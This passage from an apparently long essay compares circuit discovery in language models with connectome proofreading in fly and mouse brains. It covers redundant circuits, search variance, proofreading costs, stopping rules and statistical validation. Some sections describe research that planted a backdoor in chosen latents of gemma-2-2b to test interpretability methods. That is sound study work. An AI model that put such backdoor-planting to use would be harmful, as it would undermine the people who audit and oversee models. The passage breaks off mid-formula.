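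If two edge sets with little overlap contribute nearly the same total to the output, both preserve the model's answers. The theorem assumes that two such sets exist, and a counting argument gives conditions under which they must. The argument divides the range of possible outputs into small bins. If there are more circuits of a given size than bins, at least two must fall in the same bin. If there are enough circuits per bin, two in the same bin must also have few edges in common.

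The number of bin combinations grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts each component's whole output as one edge, so GPT-2 small has only 156 edges and about 9 × 10⁴⁶ possible circuits. Even if each prompt's output could fall into only ten bins, 47 prompts would give 10⁴⁷ combinations. That is more than the number of circuits, so the argument would no longer guarantee a match.

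The counting argument also shows only that two circuits resemble each other. Their resemblance to the full model depends on the assumption about the margin, which most small circuits don't satisfy. The proof therefore shows how several faithful circuits could arise, but not that GPT-2 small has them.

### Does the intact model use both circuits?

A circuit that can do a task when the rest of the model is turned off may not be the one the intact model uses. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that become active when other heads fail. Chen and colleagues reply that backups are a response to damage, whereas the circuits they found are active during normal operation. But their main test sets everything outside the circuit to zero, so it can't distinguish a path that is normally active from a backup.

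Their completeness results are better evidence, and they count against two independent mechanisms. Removing the first IOI circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to 46.2%, about chance, and removing the second lowered it to 45.8%. If the circuits were independent, like P and Q, removing one would leave the other to do the task. But removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, and the model still fails. Either the 96 shared edges include some that both circuits need, or the removal disrupts the rest of the model in some other way.

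The search favours this outcome because its completeness term gives higher scores to circuits whose removal breaks the model, so it tends to reject a circuit that has a fully working alternative. The low overlap may therefore hide a small set of shared edges, because the percentage counts vital and marginal edges equally. Eleven edges are enough to reach 90%, so most of the thousand or so others can add only the last few points.

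How much the circuits overlap also depends on the objective. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI several times with each of two objectives. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. We would expect this if the signals of several paths add up, because a stricter objective rules out circuits that omit some of those paths.

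Zero ablation also makes the circuits vary more. The same researchers changed the order in which ACDC tests the attention heads in a layer, an order that has no meaning in the model. With resampling, 174 edges appeared in every IOI circuit, about half of the average circuit's 353. With zero ablation, 302 edges appeared in every circuit, or 14% of the average circuit's 2,195.

These objections weaken the claim that GPT-2 small has many separate mechanisms for IOI, but they do not show that there is only one right circuit. With a 34% overlap, most of the edges still differ, and changing an arbitrary order still replaced about half of ACDC's circuit under resampling.

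### How much do circuits vary from run to run?

Two circuits can also differ because the search is noisy. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as estimating each edge's average importance over all prompts of a certain kind from a limited sample. An edge's effect varied widely from prompt to prompt, even when Méloux and colleagues ablated it exactly instead of using EAP's approximations. They also ran circuit discovery on 100 datasets resampled from the original prompts. Small changes in the data or settings gave very different circuits, and they recommend that researchers routinely report how stable their results are.

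Better scoring can reduce some of this noise. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step between the corrupted and the clean prompt equal weight, even if nearly all of the change in a signal happens in one step. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

score = Σ gradientₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

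where aₖ is the signal at step k. They call the method CEAP. To test it, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more, with similar faithfulness.

A circuit's faithfulness can also vary greatly between prompts, but Wu and colleagues consider this mostly harmless. On one prompt, a circuit's error was about 20 times the effect it should have reproduced. Such extreme scores usually came from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, so dividing even a small error by it gave a very large score.

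#### Different wordings of a task

Variation between wordings appears to be a property of the model, not just noise. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. IOI and Greater-Than circuits also depended on the template, as did circuits in Pythia-160M.

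Each template may still have one right circuit. If so, what people call "subject–verb agreement" is more than one task for the model. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. That would help predict where an intervention will work, but it would make "each task has one circuit" true by definition.

The difference matters for anyone who wants to control a model. In one case, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs when applied to another. Training models to have mostly zero weights did not clearly help. It increased the overlap between templates for the same task, but in one comparison it increased the overlap between unrelated tasks about as much.

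#### Different edges with the same effect

Circuits can also look specialised when they are not. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for word-copying circuits separately for words in different frequency ranges, which they call bands, and ran ACDC three times per band with new prompts. They used resampling, compared full output distributions and did not penalise overlap, so several of the objections to Chen and colleagues' experiment do not apply to theirs.

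In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. The gap was similarly small in the other models but statistically reliable in all five. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search, and only a little from the words.

The researchers then tested whether the edges found for only one band help that band more than the others. They added one band's own edges to the core of edges that all the bands shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, the other bands gained 81% to 97% as much as that band did. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Of the edges specific to a band, only 1% to 2% appeared in all three of its runs.

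Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuit, except in the smallest model. Circuits from repeated runs worked almost equally well on each other's prompts, even in the largest model, where only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs for a band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their test was sensitive enough to find real specialisation by training small transformers to copy a word after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six models where ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, the same procedure found differences in both the edges and their function. However, the word-frequency result depends partly on resampling. With zero ablation, the three largest models performed near chance, which left little room to detect a difference.

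Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that searches sample from a set of interchangeable circuits. The model may instead have one larger mechanism with redundant parts, and each search keeps a different selection of them. In the invented network whose output can't exceed 2, ACDC returns P or Q depending on which it tests first, although the intact network uses both. We could then say that the network has several smallest sufficient circuits but only one complete account of what it does.

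### What follows for scoring

Planted circuits can be redundant too. Masiak and colleagues confined a backdoor to chosen latents in gemma-2-2b. Keeping only the top 10 to 30 planted latents preserved the backdoor almost completely, but adding more weakened it, and the whole set usually failed to reproduce it. Other sufficient circuits mixed planted latents with ones shaped by the ordinary training examples. A benchmark that listed the whole planted set as the right answer would mark the working selections as incomplete.

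One solution is to give credit for any correct circuit. In the network whose output can't exceed 2, a scorer could compare the discovered circuit with a list containing P, Q and the pair, and use the best match. Q would then get a precision and recall of 1, instead of the 0 it would get if the list contained only P. When Q is only a backup, the list should leave it out. But this method requires knowing every acceptable circuit. The XOR network had only six hidden neurons, yet 85 circuits passed the test, so such a list is practical only for very small or specially designed models.

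Researchers can also score a circuit by whether it lies in the right region, as Masiak and colleagues did. This method accepts any of the working selections, but it would also give a perfect score to a single planted latent that does nothing useful, so it must be combined with a test of behaviour.

Researchers can also compare two circuits by whether they do the same job, regardless of their edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each band's circuit on prompts from the other bands. They also copied the model's internal activity on a prompt from one band into its run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, which suggests that the model represents the answer in much the same way for common and rare words. Tests like these can show that two circuits are interchangeable, but not which edges the intact model uses.

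Ordinary edge counts are still reasonable for models trained with strict interchange intervention training, which requires the output to change in a specified way when a planted component's signal changes. Training would penalise a full duplicate elsewhere in the network because it would preserve the old output. This gives more reason to trust the list of components than the list of edges.

The purpose of the circuit also affects how much the lack of a unique answer matters. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control even if others would serve equally well. In the invented network, either P or Q is enough to predict the output, but stopping the network from outputting "Mary" requires finding both.

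### Why a connectome has only one right answer

A neurite, one of the thin branches of a neuron, follows a single path through the tissue, so two reconstructions that connect it to different cells can't both be right.

Brains also have different structures that can perform the same function. Biologists call this "degeneracy", and Bayat Makou and colleagues apply the term to their circuits. This redundancy doesn't make a wiring diagram ambiguous. If two pathways can each produce a movement, the connectome includes both, and a proofreader never has to decide which one is responsible. But a circuit search has to choose between them, because it aims to leave out anything the behaviour doesn't need.

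## What does human proofreading cost, and when can it stop?

A connectome has one right answer, which proofreaders can look for in the image, but this takes years. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Twenty-nine proofreaders worked on the map over three years, and the team estimates their total effort at 44 person-years for 166,691 neurons.

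An earlier project, FlyWire, mapped the whole brain of a female fly. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, estimate that proofreading its 139,255 neurons took 33 person-years. They timed a sample of the work, found an average of 79 seconds per edit (one join or one cut), and multiplied by the 3,013,513 edits in the released version. They call the figure rough, partly because many contributors were studying the neurons while correcting them.

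In the mouse, the slowest proofreading job is extending axons, the long thin branches that carry a neuron's output. The MICrONS project imaged about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, report 1,046,656 edits by 16 September 2024. By then, 1,433 of the 84,035 neurons that the project had separated into individual cells had proofread axons. One axon takes between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 of these a week, so an axon can take from a day to two and a half weeks. *Proofreading and Data Quality* gives 30 hours as a possible figure for a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell type in the cortex. An earlier, smaller mouse project needed less time per cell because the imaged block cut most axons short. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues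 (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, estimate that proofreading its 362 pyramidal cells took about 1,300 hours.

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at this resolution. *Scaling connectomics*, from the British research charity Wellcome, estimates that proofreading such a map with current technology might take about 100,000 person-years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, citing the same study, reports that the mouse brain has 70 million neurons and that mapping it could take up to 17 years.

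The table converts these figures to hours per neuron, using FlyWire's assumption of 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Reconstruction | Neurons | Proofreading effort | Hours per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain (part of a female fly's brain) | about 25,000 | over 50 person-years | 4 |
| FlyWire (female fly's brain) | 139,255 | 33 person-years | 0.5 |
| Male fly's brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 44 person-years | 0.5 |
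| Pyramidal cells in a small block of mouse cortex | 362 | 1,300 hours | 3.6 |
| Whole mouse brain (estimate) | 70 million | 100,000 person-years | 2.9 |

The drop from four hours to half an hour overstates the progress because FlyWire and the male fly include the optic lobes, which the hemibrain mostly lacks and where neurons are shorter. FlyWire's optic lobe neurons average 0.69 millimetres in length, compared with 2.13 millimetres for neurons in the central brain. The mouse estimate assumes that most neurons will be much easier to proofread than a large pyramidal cell. If each took 30 hours, proofreading 70 million neurons would take over a million person-years.

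Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts Wellcome's costs for the mouse: $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Payne writes that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, though these figures give 86% to 95%. Payne's organisation, the non-profit E11 Bio, is developing a method to replace most proofreading. Proofreading would cost $100 to $300 per neuron, which is not unusually high, but the total is large because a mouse brain has so many neurons. *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* puts the cost of a reconstructed neuron at about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from $16,500 for the first worm connectome.

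### How teams divide the work

Proofreaders of the male fly began by attaching stray cell bodies to their main branches. They then split the major false merges, starting with segments that had many synapses or mattered for other reasons, such as passing through the neck. They had to do this early because joining another fragment to a segment that already contains two neurons makes the false merge larger. They then traced the main branches, or backbones, of each neuron and started attaching the loose fragments.

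Proofreaders attached fragments in two ways. They either judged whether two touching segments proposed by software belonged together, or started from a fragment and followed it through the image until it reached a backbone. The team tried to trace every fragment with at least 100 synaptic connections, and in some regions every fragment with at least 50. At the end, proofreaders looked at whole neurons, often side by side with others of the same type, because a missing branch is easier to notice when a similar neuron has it.

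FlyWire used a similar order. Its professional proofreaders first corrected every segment in the central brain that contained a nucleus. They then took the remaining segments in descending order of synapse count, down to 100 synapses, and finished with smaller ones that had at least one connection of 15 or more synapses.

Both teams stopped at a threshold because the remaining fragments are numerous and small. The male fly's map still has 84.6 million loose fragments, of which only 5,329 have 100 or more synaptic connections. In FlyWire, 44.7% of receiving sites are attached to a proofread neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculate that raising this to 50% would require work on more than 700,000 further fragments. At the rate Berg and colleagues assume, 200 such fragments per person per day, that would take about 14 person-years.

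For many purposes the small fragments make little difference. *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila* cites a useful and reproducible wiring diagram that left out 56% of all receiving sites. Losing a single large branch can matter more, because it can hold all of a neuron's synapses in one region and so connect it to whole populations of partners. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* compared neurons in one part of the fly brain before and after intensive proofreading. The extra proofreading identified the partners at many more synapses, but the share of input that a neuron received from each partner stayed largely the same.

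New proofreaders on the male fly project trained for at least six weeks on a separate copy of the data, and two senior proofreaders reviewed other people's work. Double-checking every edit would be too expensive, so teams reserve it for the data that their conclusions depend on. In the 2022 mouse study, people twice reviewed each of the 2,433 synapses that software had detected between pyramidal cells, and accepted 1,972. FlyWire lets several people label the same neuron and shows who wrote each label, so anyone who disagrees can ask the person who wrote it. The community resolves disagreements over time.

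### How many errors are left?

After the 362 pyramidal cells were corrected, one annotator spent 18 hours checking 12 of them for remaining errors. The audit covered 18.7 millimetres of dendrite (the branches that receive most of a neuron's input) and 3.6 millimetres of axon.

| | False splits | Synapses lost | False merges | Synapses wrongly added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
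| Dendrites (incoming synapses) | 3 | 160 | 3 | 117 | 99% | 99% |
| Axons (outgoing synapses) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 98% | 99% |

These excellent figures describe only the trunks of the dendrites. Excitatory synapses usually sit on spines, the tiny knobs along a dendrite, and the software often fails to attach a spine to its trunk. On four sampled stretches of dendrite, Dorkenwald and colleagues found 126 spines missing, a recall of 88%. If trunk and spine errors are independent, the reconstruction has about 87% of the synapses on spines (0.99 × 0.88). The audit also excluded splits where damaged images had interrupted the segmentation for three or more consecutive sections.

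The percentages are based on very few errors. Three false merges were found, but the true average for samples of this size could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9, and the number of synapses lost or gained depends on where each error falls. A larger sample would help, but auditing took an hour and a half per cell, compared with 3.6 hours for correction, so auditing all 362 cells would have added over 40% to the time spent on correction.

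FlyWire's audit was larger and partly blind. Expert proofreaders reviewed 3,106 segments that looked suspicious, with 826 randomly chosen neurons mixed in, and did not know which were which. Comparing the random neurons before and after this review gave an F1 score of 99.2%. The score is based on volume, and most of a fly neuron's receiving sites are on thin twigs that contribute little volume. FlyWire's proofreaders worked on backbones and added twigs only when they came across them or a researcher wanted them, and reviewers who do the same will leave most of the same twigs unattached. A reconstruction can therefore score 99.2% even when more than half of its receiving sites belong to no proofread neuron.

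### How much of the work can software do?

Software already makes many of the corrections. In the MICrONS volume, 7,050 segmented objects each contained two or more cell bodies, for a total of 17,753 neurons. Bae and colleagues used people and a program called NEURD to separate nearly all of these neurons. NEURD makes cuts where a neuron's shape or branching is implausible. It also removed pieces of axon wrongly fused to dendrites. In total, it made more than 164,000 edits across the volume.

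*Autoproof* (2025) proposes training a program on proofreaders' past decisions to accept or reject proposed joins. The program can be retrained as proofreaders make more decisions. Berg and colleagues used the method on fragments in the male fly that were too small for people to examine. They checked a random sample of its proposals by hand and set a threshold at which they expected about 3% to be wrong. The program then made about 200,000 joins without human review.

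Joining these fragments would have taken one person about four years at 200 a day. The joins raised the share of connections with a traced neuron on both sides by 1.3 percentage points. An error rate of 3% implies about 6,000 wrong joins. The average fragment carried 13 or 14 synaptic sites, so around 80,000 of the map's roughly 358 million sites are now on the wrong neuron. The team accepted this because each fragment is small. The same error rate would be unacceptable for joins between large branches, where one mistake can fuse two neurons.

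For axons, the largest reported gain comes from PATHFINDER, an AI system that evaluates different ways to assemble fragments by whether the resulting shape is plausible for a neuron. On the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier methods. Its developers calculate that it could speed up proofreading by as much as 84 times relative to earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. If the full gain applied to all of Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, about 1,200 would remain, which is still 27 times the effort behind the male fly.

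Payne's organisation prefers changing the tissue to changing the software. Its method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce a random combination of proteins, visible as colours under a light microscope. Eighteen proteins allow 262,144 combinations, so two pieces with different colours probably belong to different neurons even if they touch. Payne expected this and other savings to cut the cost of a mouse connectome a hundredfold within five years, but that was a forecast by the method's developer.

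How software compares with a trained person depends on the task. Bae and colleagues compared the automatic segmentation of the MICrONS volume with proofread cells and found that it had assigned 99% of the inputs on dendrites correctly. The synapse detector used on the male fly has a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81. This is close to the 0.8 that Scheffer and colleagues gave for trained people marking receiving sites in the hemibrain, though the images and tests were different. People are still needed most for long axons and for the errors that damaged images cause.

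### When can proofreading stop?

A team with no ground truth can't calculate how many errors remain, but it can see how much its corrections are still changing the map. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) turned this into a stopping rule in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*. They rebuilt a connectome as it was at eleven points in its editing history and calculated 15 measures of the whole graph at each point, such as the number of disconnected pieces and how unequally connections are distributed among neurons. They then fitted a curve to each measure to estimate the value it was approaching.

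Suppose every 10,000 edits halve the remaining distance between a measure and its final value. The measure has covered 50% of the distance after 10,000 edits, 75% after 20,000 and 87.5% after 30,000. A team that has made 30,000 edits can then project that the measure will cover 99% of the distance after about 66,000.

Martinez and colleagues tried this on a zebrafish spinal cord reconstruction that had received 50,000 edits over about 5,300 hours. Six of the 15 measures were levelling off, and from their curves the team estimated that these six would reach 99% of their final values after an average of 71,000 edits. Adding one standard deviation gave a cautious limit of 89,000. At the rate so far, more than six minutes per edit, it would take about 2,200 more hours to reach 71,000 edits and about 4,100 to reach 89,000.

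The fly hemibrain was a useful check because its proofreading had already finished. Twelve of the 15 measures levelled off, and together they suggested that the 1,732,048 edits had brought the graph more than 95% of the way to completion. Under the rule, the team would have stopped at about the point where it did. But the forecast became stable only after 1.2 million edits, or about 70% of the work, and in the zebrafish only after 56% of the predicted total. A team therefore can't use this method to set a budget before it starts proofreading.

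#### Why a settled measure can be wrong

Two connectomes can have the same overall statistics but different wiring. Suppose neuron A connects to C and B connects to D, but the reconstruction swaps the ends of the two axons, so A appears to connect to D and B to C. Every neuron still has the right number of connections, and the graph has the right number of pieces, but anyone who studies the pathway from A to C will get the wrong answer. Martinez and colleagues accept that their measures are proxies and recommend further proofreading for each specific question.

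A measure may also stop changing because the team has run out of one kind of correction. Most edits to the zebrafish reconstruction were joins, and proofreaders concentrated on neurons that pass through one slice in the middle of the volume. The curves show the effect of more work of that kind. The measures could start changing again if the team searched for false merges or moved to another part of the spinal cord. Martinez and colleagues also kept the list of detected synapses fixed, so editing could not add a synapse that the detector had missed.

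Another weakness is that the combined forecast for the zebrafish leaves out the nine measures that had not begun to settle, which are the ones that would be evidence against stopping. The fraction of zebrafish synapses that join two fully proofread cells was still only about 20%. Martinez and colleagues put the same fraction at only 36% for the hemibrain, even though their rule indicates that it is more than 95% complete.

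Tracking changes in individual connections would avoid some of these problems. *Network-wise statistics* does this for 163 inhibitory neurons in the mouse cortex over the first 15 months of their proofreading. It compares the network at two dates by

‖A(t₁) − A(t₂)‖

where A is a table of the connection strength between every pair of neurons, and the double bars mean squaring every change, adding the squares and taking the square root. If one connection goes from 0 to 30 synapses, the distance is 30. If a hundred connections gain one synapse each, the distance is only 10, although the network has gained more than three times as many synapses. The swapped axons would show up here once a proofreader corrected them. The distance can't reveal errors that nobody has corrected, and it gives no indication of whether a change matters to a particular question.

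To find out when proofreading can stop, researchers can replay the recorded edits, leaving some out or changing their order, and see how this affects the result they care about, such as how often one cell type connects to another. If the result is stable after a tenth of the edits, in whatever order, further proofreading is unlikely to change it. If it depends on a few edits to large branches, a team starting a new volume should look for errors of that kind first. MICrONS now has a programme that lets outside researchers request the proofreading their question needs.

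### What would it cost to proofread a circuit?

Circuits are small compared with connectomes, but slow to read. When the AI company Anthropic presented its circuit-tracing method in 2025, it wrote that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. That estimate is for understanding the circuits, not for finding and correcting errors in them.

The table gives a rough estimate of the time needed to check circuits and models from earlier sections, assuming a person takes one minute per edge.

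| What is checked | Edges | Time at one minute per edge |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC's Greater-Than circuit | 68 | 1.1 hours |
| ACDC's IOI circuit | 402 | 6.7 hours |
| The smaller of Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits | 1,158 | 19 hours |
| EAP-IG's IOI circuit | 6,498 | 108 hours |
| Every edge in GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 542 hours |
| Every edge in Llama-3.2-1B | 386,713 | 3.2 person-years |
| Every edge in CodeLlama-13B | 3.88 million | 32 person-years |

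Checking a published circuit would therefore take days. Checking every edge in CodeLlama-13B would take about as long as proofreading a fly's whole brain, and would cover only one behaviour.

The one-minute figure is an assumption. At FlyWire's 79 seconds per edit, the 1,158-edge circuit would take 25 hours to proofread. But times in connectomics vary widely with the difficulty of the correction. Martinez and colleagues cite an average of 43 minutes, including training, to find, confirm and make a single cut in the MICrONS volume. At that rate, the same circuit would take 830 hours.

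#### What would the proofreader look at?

The proofreader would have the results of interventions instead of an image. For example, one edge in the IOI circuit runs from a head that detects the repeated name to a head that steers later heads away from that name. The proofreader would want to know how much the answer changes on each prompt when only the signal along this edge comes from a corrupted sentence. A large effect on a few prompts may mean something different from a small effect on all of them. The change should also exceed the change from patching comparable edges.

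The proofreader could then check whether the edge does what the explanation requires. If it signals that "John" has already appeared, patching it should make the name movers attend more to "John". If patching changes the answer but not their attention, the edge may be real but serve a different function. Repeating the test with the edge's signal replaced by its average, and then by zero, would show whether the edge carries information about the sentence or only a constant.

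A program can run all these tests before the person starts proofreading. Testing 1,158 edges on 100 prompts with three kinds of replacement takes 347,400 runs, a modest amount of computing for a model as small as GPT-2. The person can then spend their minute on judgement, such as deciding whether a weak effect is enough to keep an edge. This makes circuits less work for a person to examine than brain tissue, where someone has to follow a branch through the image by eye.

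The judgement may be less reliable, because people may disagree about which replacement signal to use or how large an effect an edge needs. They would need a written rule and then a test of whether they apply it the same way. Suppose two people independently judge the same 100 edges and each rejects 80%. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 90%, they have achieved about 69% of the possible improvement over chance (22 of 32 percentage points).

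#### Sampling instead of checking everything

A team could also audit a sample, as Dorkenwald and colleagues did with their 12 cells. If a proofreader checks 100 randomly chosen edges from a circuit and confirms 80, the circuit's precision under that test is probably between 71% and 87%. The check takes less than two hours, and a larger circuit would not need a larger sample.

Recall takes far longer to estimate. Suppose the proofreader spends five hours on 300 of the edges that the search rejected and finds no real ones. At 95% confidence, the true share could still be as high as 1%. GPT-2 small has about 31,300 edges outside the 1,158-edge circuit, so more than 300 real edges could be missing. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 50 hours of checking 3,000 edges and finding no real ones. Starting with the edges that the search only just rejected would probably find missing edges sooner,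 but it would overlook edges that the search method systematically scores too low, such as those involving backup heads.

Checking components before individual edges could also save time, as the order of work in connectomics suggests. A wrongly included component, like a false merge, can add many errors at once. GPT-2 small has only 156 components, so a proofreader could examine them all in under three hours and discard every edge of those that play no part.

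#### Why the work is harder to reuse

Each correction to FlyWire helps everyone who uses that part of the map, whatever they study. More than 200 people have contributed over 100 edits each, partly because they needed those neurons for their own research. The result of checking a circuit, however, applies only to one behaviour, on one set of prompts, with one kind of ablation. It may save little work even on another circuit for the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits share only 96 edges, so someone who had spent 19 hours checking the first would save about an hour and a half on the second.

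This also limits the kind of automation *Autoproof* uses. The program could learn from thousands of earlier decisions because correct joins look much the same throughout a fly's brain. It is less clear that a program trained on decisions about edges in an IOI circuit could assess edges in another task or model.

A stopping rule based on a circuit's overall score would have the same problem as one based on a connectome's overall statistics. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 11 edges were enough for more than 90% accuracy on IOI. A proofreader who began with those would see the score level off after 11 minutes, with 19 hours of checking still to go. Most of the remaining edges might hardly matter, but the best three of those 11 probably work only because of zero ablation. When to stop depends on the claim. A proofreader checking the claim that a certain head copies the name can stop once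 the tests on that head and its connections agree. The claim that the model doesn't use a person's gender requires further searching among the edges that the program rejected.

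## How can a circuit be validated when nobody knows the true one?

Without a reference circuit, researchers can judge a circuit one edge at a time or test it as a whole. A correct circuit should do the task as well as the full model does, the rest of the model should fail without it, and every edge in it should matter. Some of these tests can pass a wrong circuit, and they can also fail a correct one, so researchers need to know which errors each test can detect.

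### Three requirements as statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents a statistical test for each requirement. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers keep unless the data make it implausible.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model prompt by prompt. If they are equally good, each should beat the other about half the time. The null hypothesis is

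| P(circuit scores higher than model) − 1/2 | < ε

Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so a circuit fails only if the data show that it outscores the model on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of prompts. A circuit that outscores the model on 70 of 100 prompts fails, but one that does so on 7 of 10 passes, because ten prompts are too few to rule out a true rate of 60%. The test also ignores the size of each difference. A circuit passes if it scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest, but fails if its logit difference is always 0.01 below the model's.

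The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining model's scores with the full model's. If the circuit contained everything needed for the task, the two sets of scores should be unrelated across prompts. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships, then measure it again with the scores shuffled among the prompts. The circuit fails if the relationship is clearly stronger in the real pairing than in the shuffled ones, since something outside the circuit must still carry information about the task. A correct circuit can also fail if removing it activates a backup path that can still do the task.

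The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. Removing almost any edge changes the score a little, so Shi and colleagues estimated how much removing a useless edge changes it. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the average change in score, repeating this 10,000 times for the circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for the others. Removing an edge in the original circuit should have a larger effect than removing about 90% of these random edges. If there is strong evidence that it doesn't, even after correcting for the number of edges tested, the edge is considered unnecessary and the circuit fails. The test is less reliable when edges are redundant, because if two edges do the same job, each looks unnecessary while the other is present.

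| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" tokens (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| List reversal (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the induction task, a small transformer continues a sequence it has already seen, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The two compiled circuits passed every test, so the tests don't reject a correct circuit when the rest of the network carries no signal.

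The two circuits from GPT-2 small, Greater-Than and IOI, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, without making either less faithful. Converting the published diagrams into edge lists probably introduced some of these edges. The Docstring circuit passed the minimality test even though, on its own, it ranks a wrong answer above the right one. That test detects only spurious edges, so a circuit that lacks most of the mechanism can still pass.

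Passing an equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a problem in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often wrong circuits pass. Tests on ordinary prompts may also miss rare failures. Geng and colleagues mention a complementary method, Adversarial Circuit Evaluation, which searches for inputs on which a published circuit and the full model behave differently.

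### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Shi and colleagues considered these tests strict, so they added two that only check whether the circuit does better than chance. One compares its faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the induction and Docstring circuits beat those containing 30%.

This result is good evidence that the IOI edges are not arbitrary, but a circuit with many spurious edges could achieve it too. A random circuit with 90% of the model's edges lacks about a tenth of the edges in any particular circuit, or roughly 100 of the 1,041 in the IOI reference, and a single missing edge can stop a circuit from working.

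Small random circuits are even easier to outperform if researchers choose the edges independently. A random selection of 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges has about a 1 in 34,000 chance of containing all three edges of a given three-edge path, so most of the selected edges carry no signal from input to output. Shi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by building their random circuits from complete paths.

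The other test compares the damage from deleting the circuit with the damage from deleting a random set of the same size. This test works poorly for large circuits. Suppose a behaviour fails if any one of ten particular components is missing. Deleting a random 5% of all components removes at least one of the ten 40% of the time, while deleting a random half does so 99.9% of the time. If a circuit covers half the model, the behaviour will almost always disappear whether researchers delete the circuit or a random set.

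Masiak and colleagues compared their sparse adapters with ordinary dense ones, in which every latent can be active at once. They trained twelve groups of models with the same kind of backdoor, varying the base model, the layers and the type of adapter. In six groups, five of which used dense adapters, the median circuit covered at least 58% of the latents, and deleting a random set of the same size typically removed the backdoor completely. In the other six, the median circuit covered 41% or less, and the backdoor typically still worked on 80% to 100% of prompts after a random deletion. The dense circuits had all passed the search's own tests of necessity and sufficiency, so passing them did not show that those particular latents mattered.

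Researchers can also check whether deleting the circuit harms anything else. Masiak and colleagues scored how well models followed ordinary instructions after the deletion, with 1 meaning no loss. In gemma-2-2b with adapters on nine layers, the median score was 0.98 for the sparse adapters and 0.28 for the dense ones. The low score is evidence that the dense circuits included latents with other jobs. But this test would miss spurious latents that can be deleted without harm.

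The same problem affects tests that keep a circuit instead of deleting it. Seth and colleagues found IOI circuits with perfect patching scores in both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. The Llama circuit scored 7.2 times as high on the task as a random selection of the same size, but the Gemma circuit scored only 1.2 times as high. Most of the Gemma circuit's performance apparently came from how many components it kept rather than which ones.

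The result also depends on the kind of ablation. With resampling, Shi and colleagues found that replacing the signals in only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than replacing them throughout the model, but this did not happen with zero ablation. This is possibly because replacing everything gives the model's ordinary answer to the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts and can push the output further away. They concluded that deletion alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

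#### Giving the random opponent the same search

A random circuit is also an easy opponent because nobody searched for it. The discovered circuit is the best that a program could find among an enormous number of candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a fairer comparison, in which researchers randomise the model's weights, run the same discovery method on the result, and score the circuit it finds. They repeat this with B randomised models and calculate

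p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

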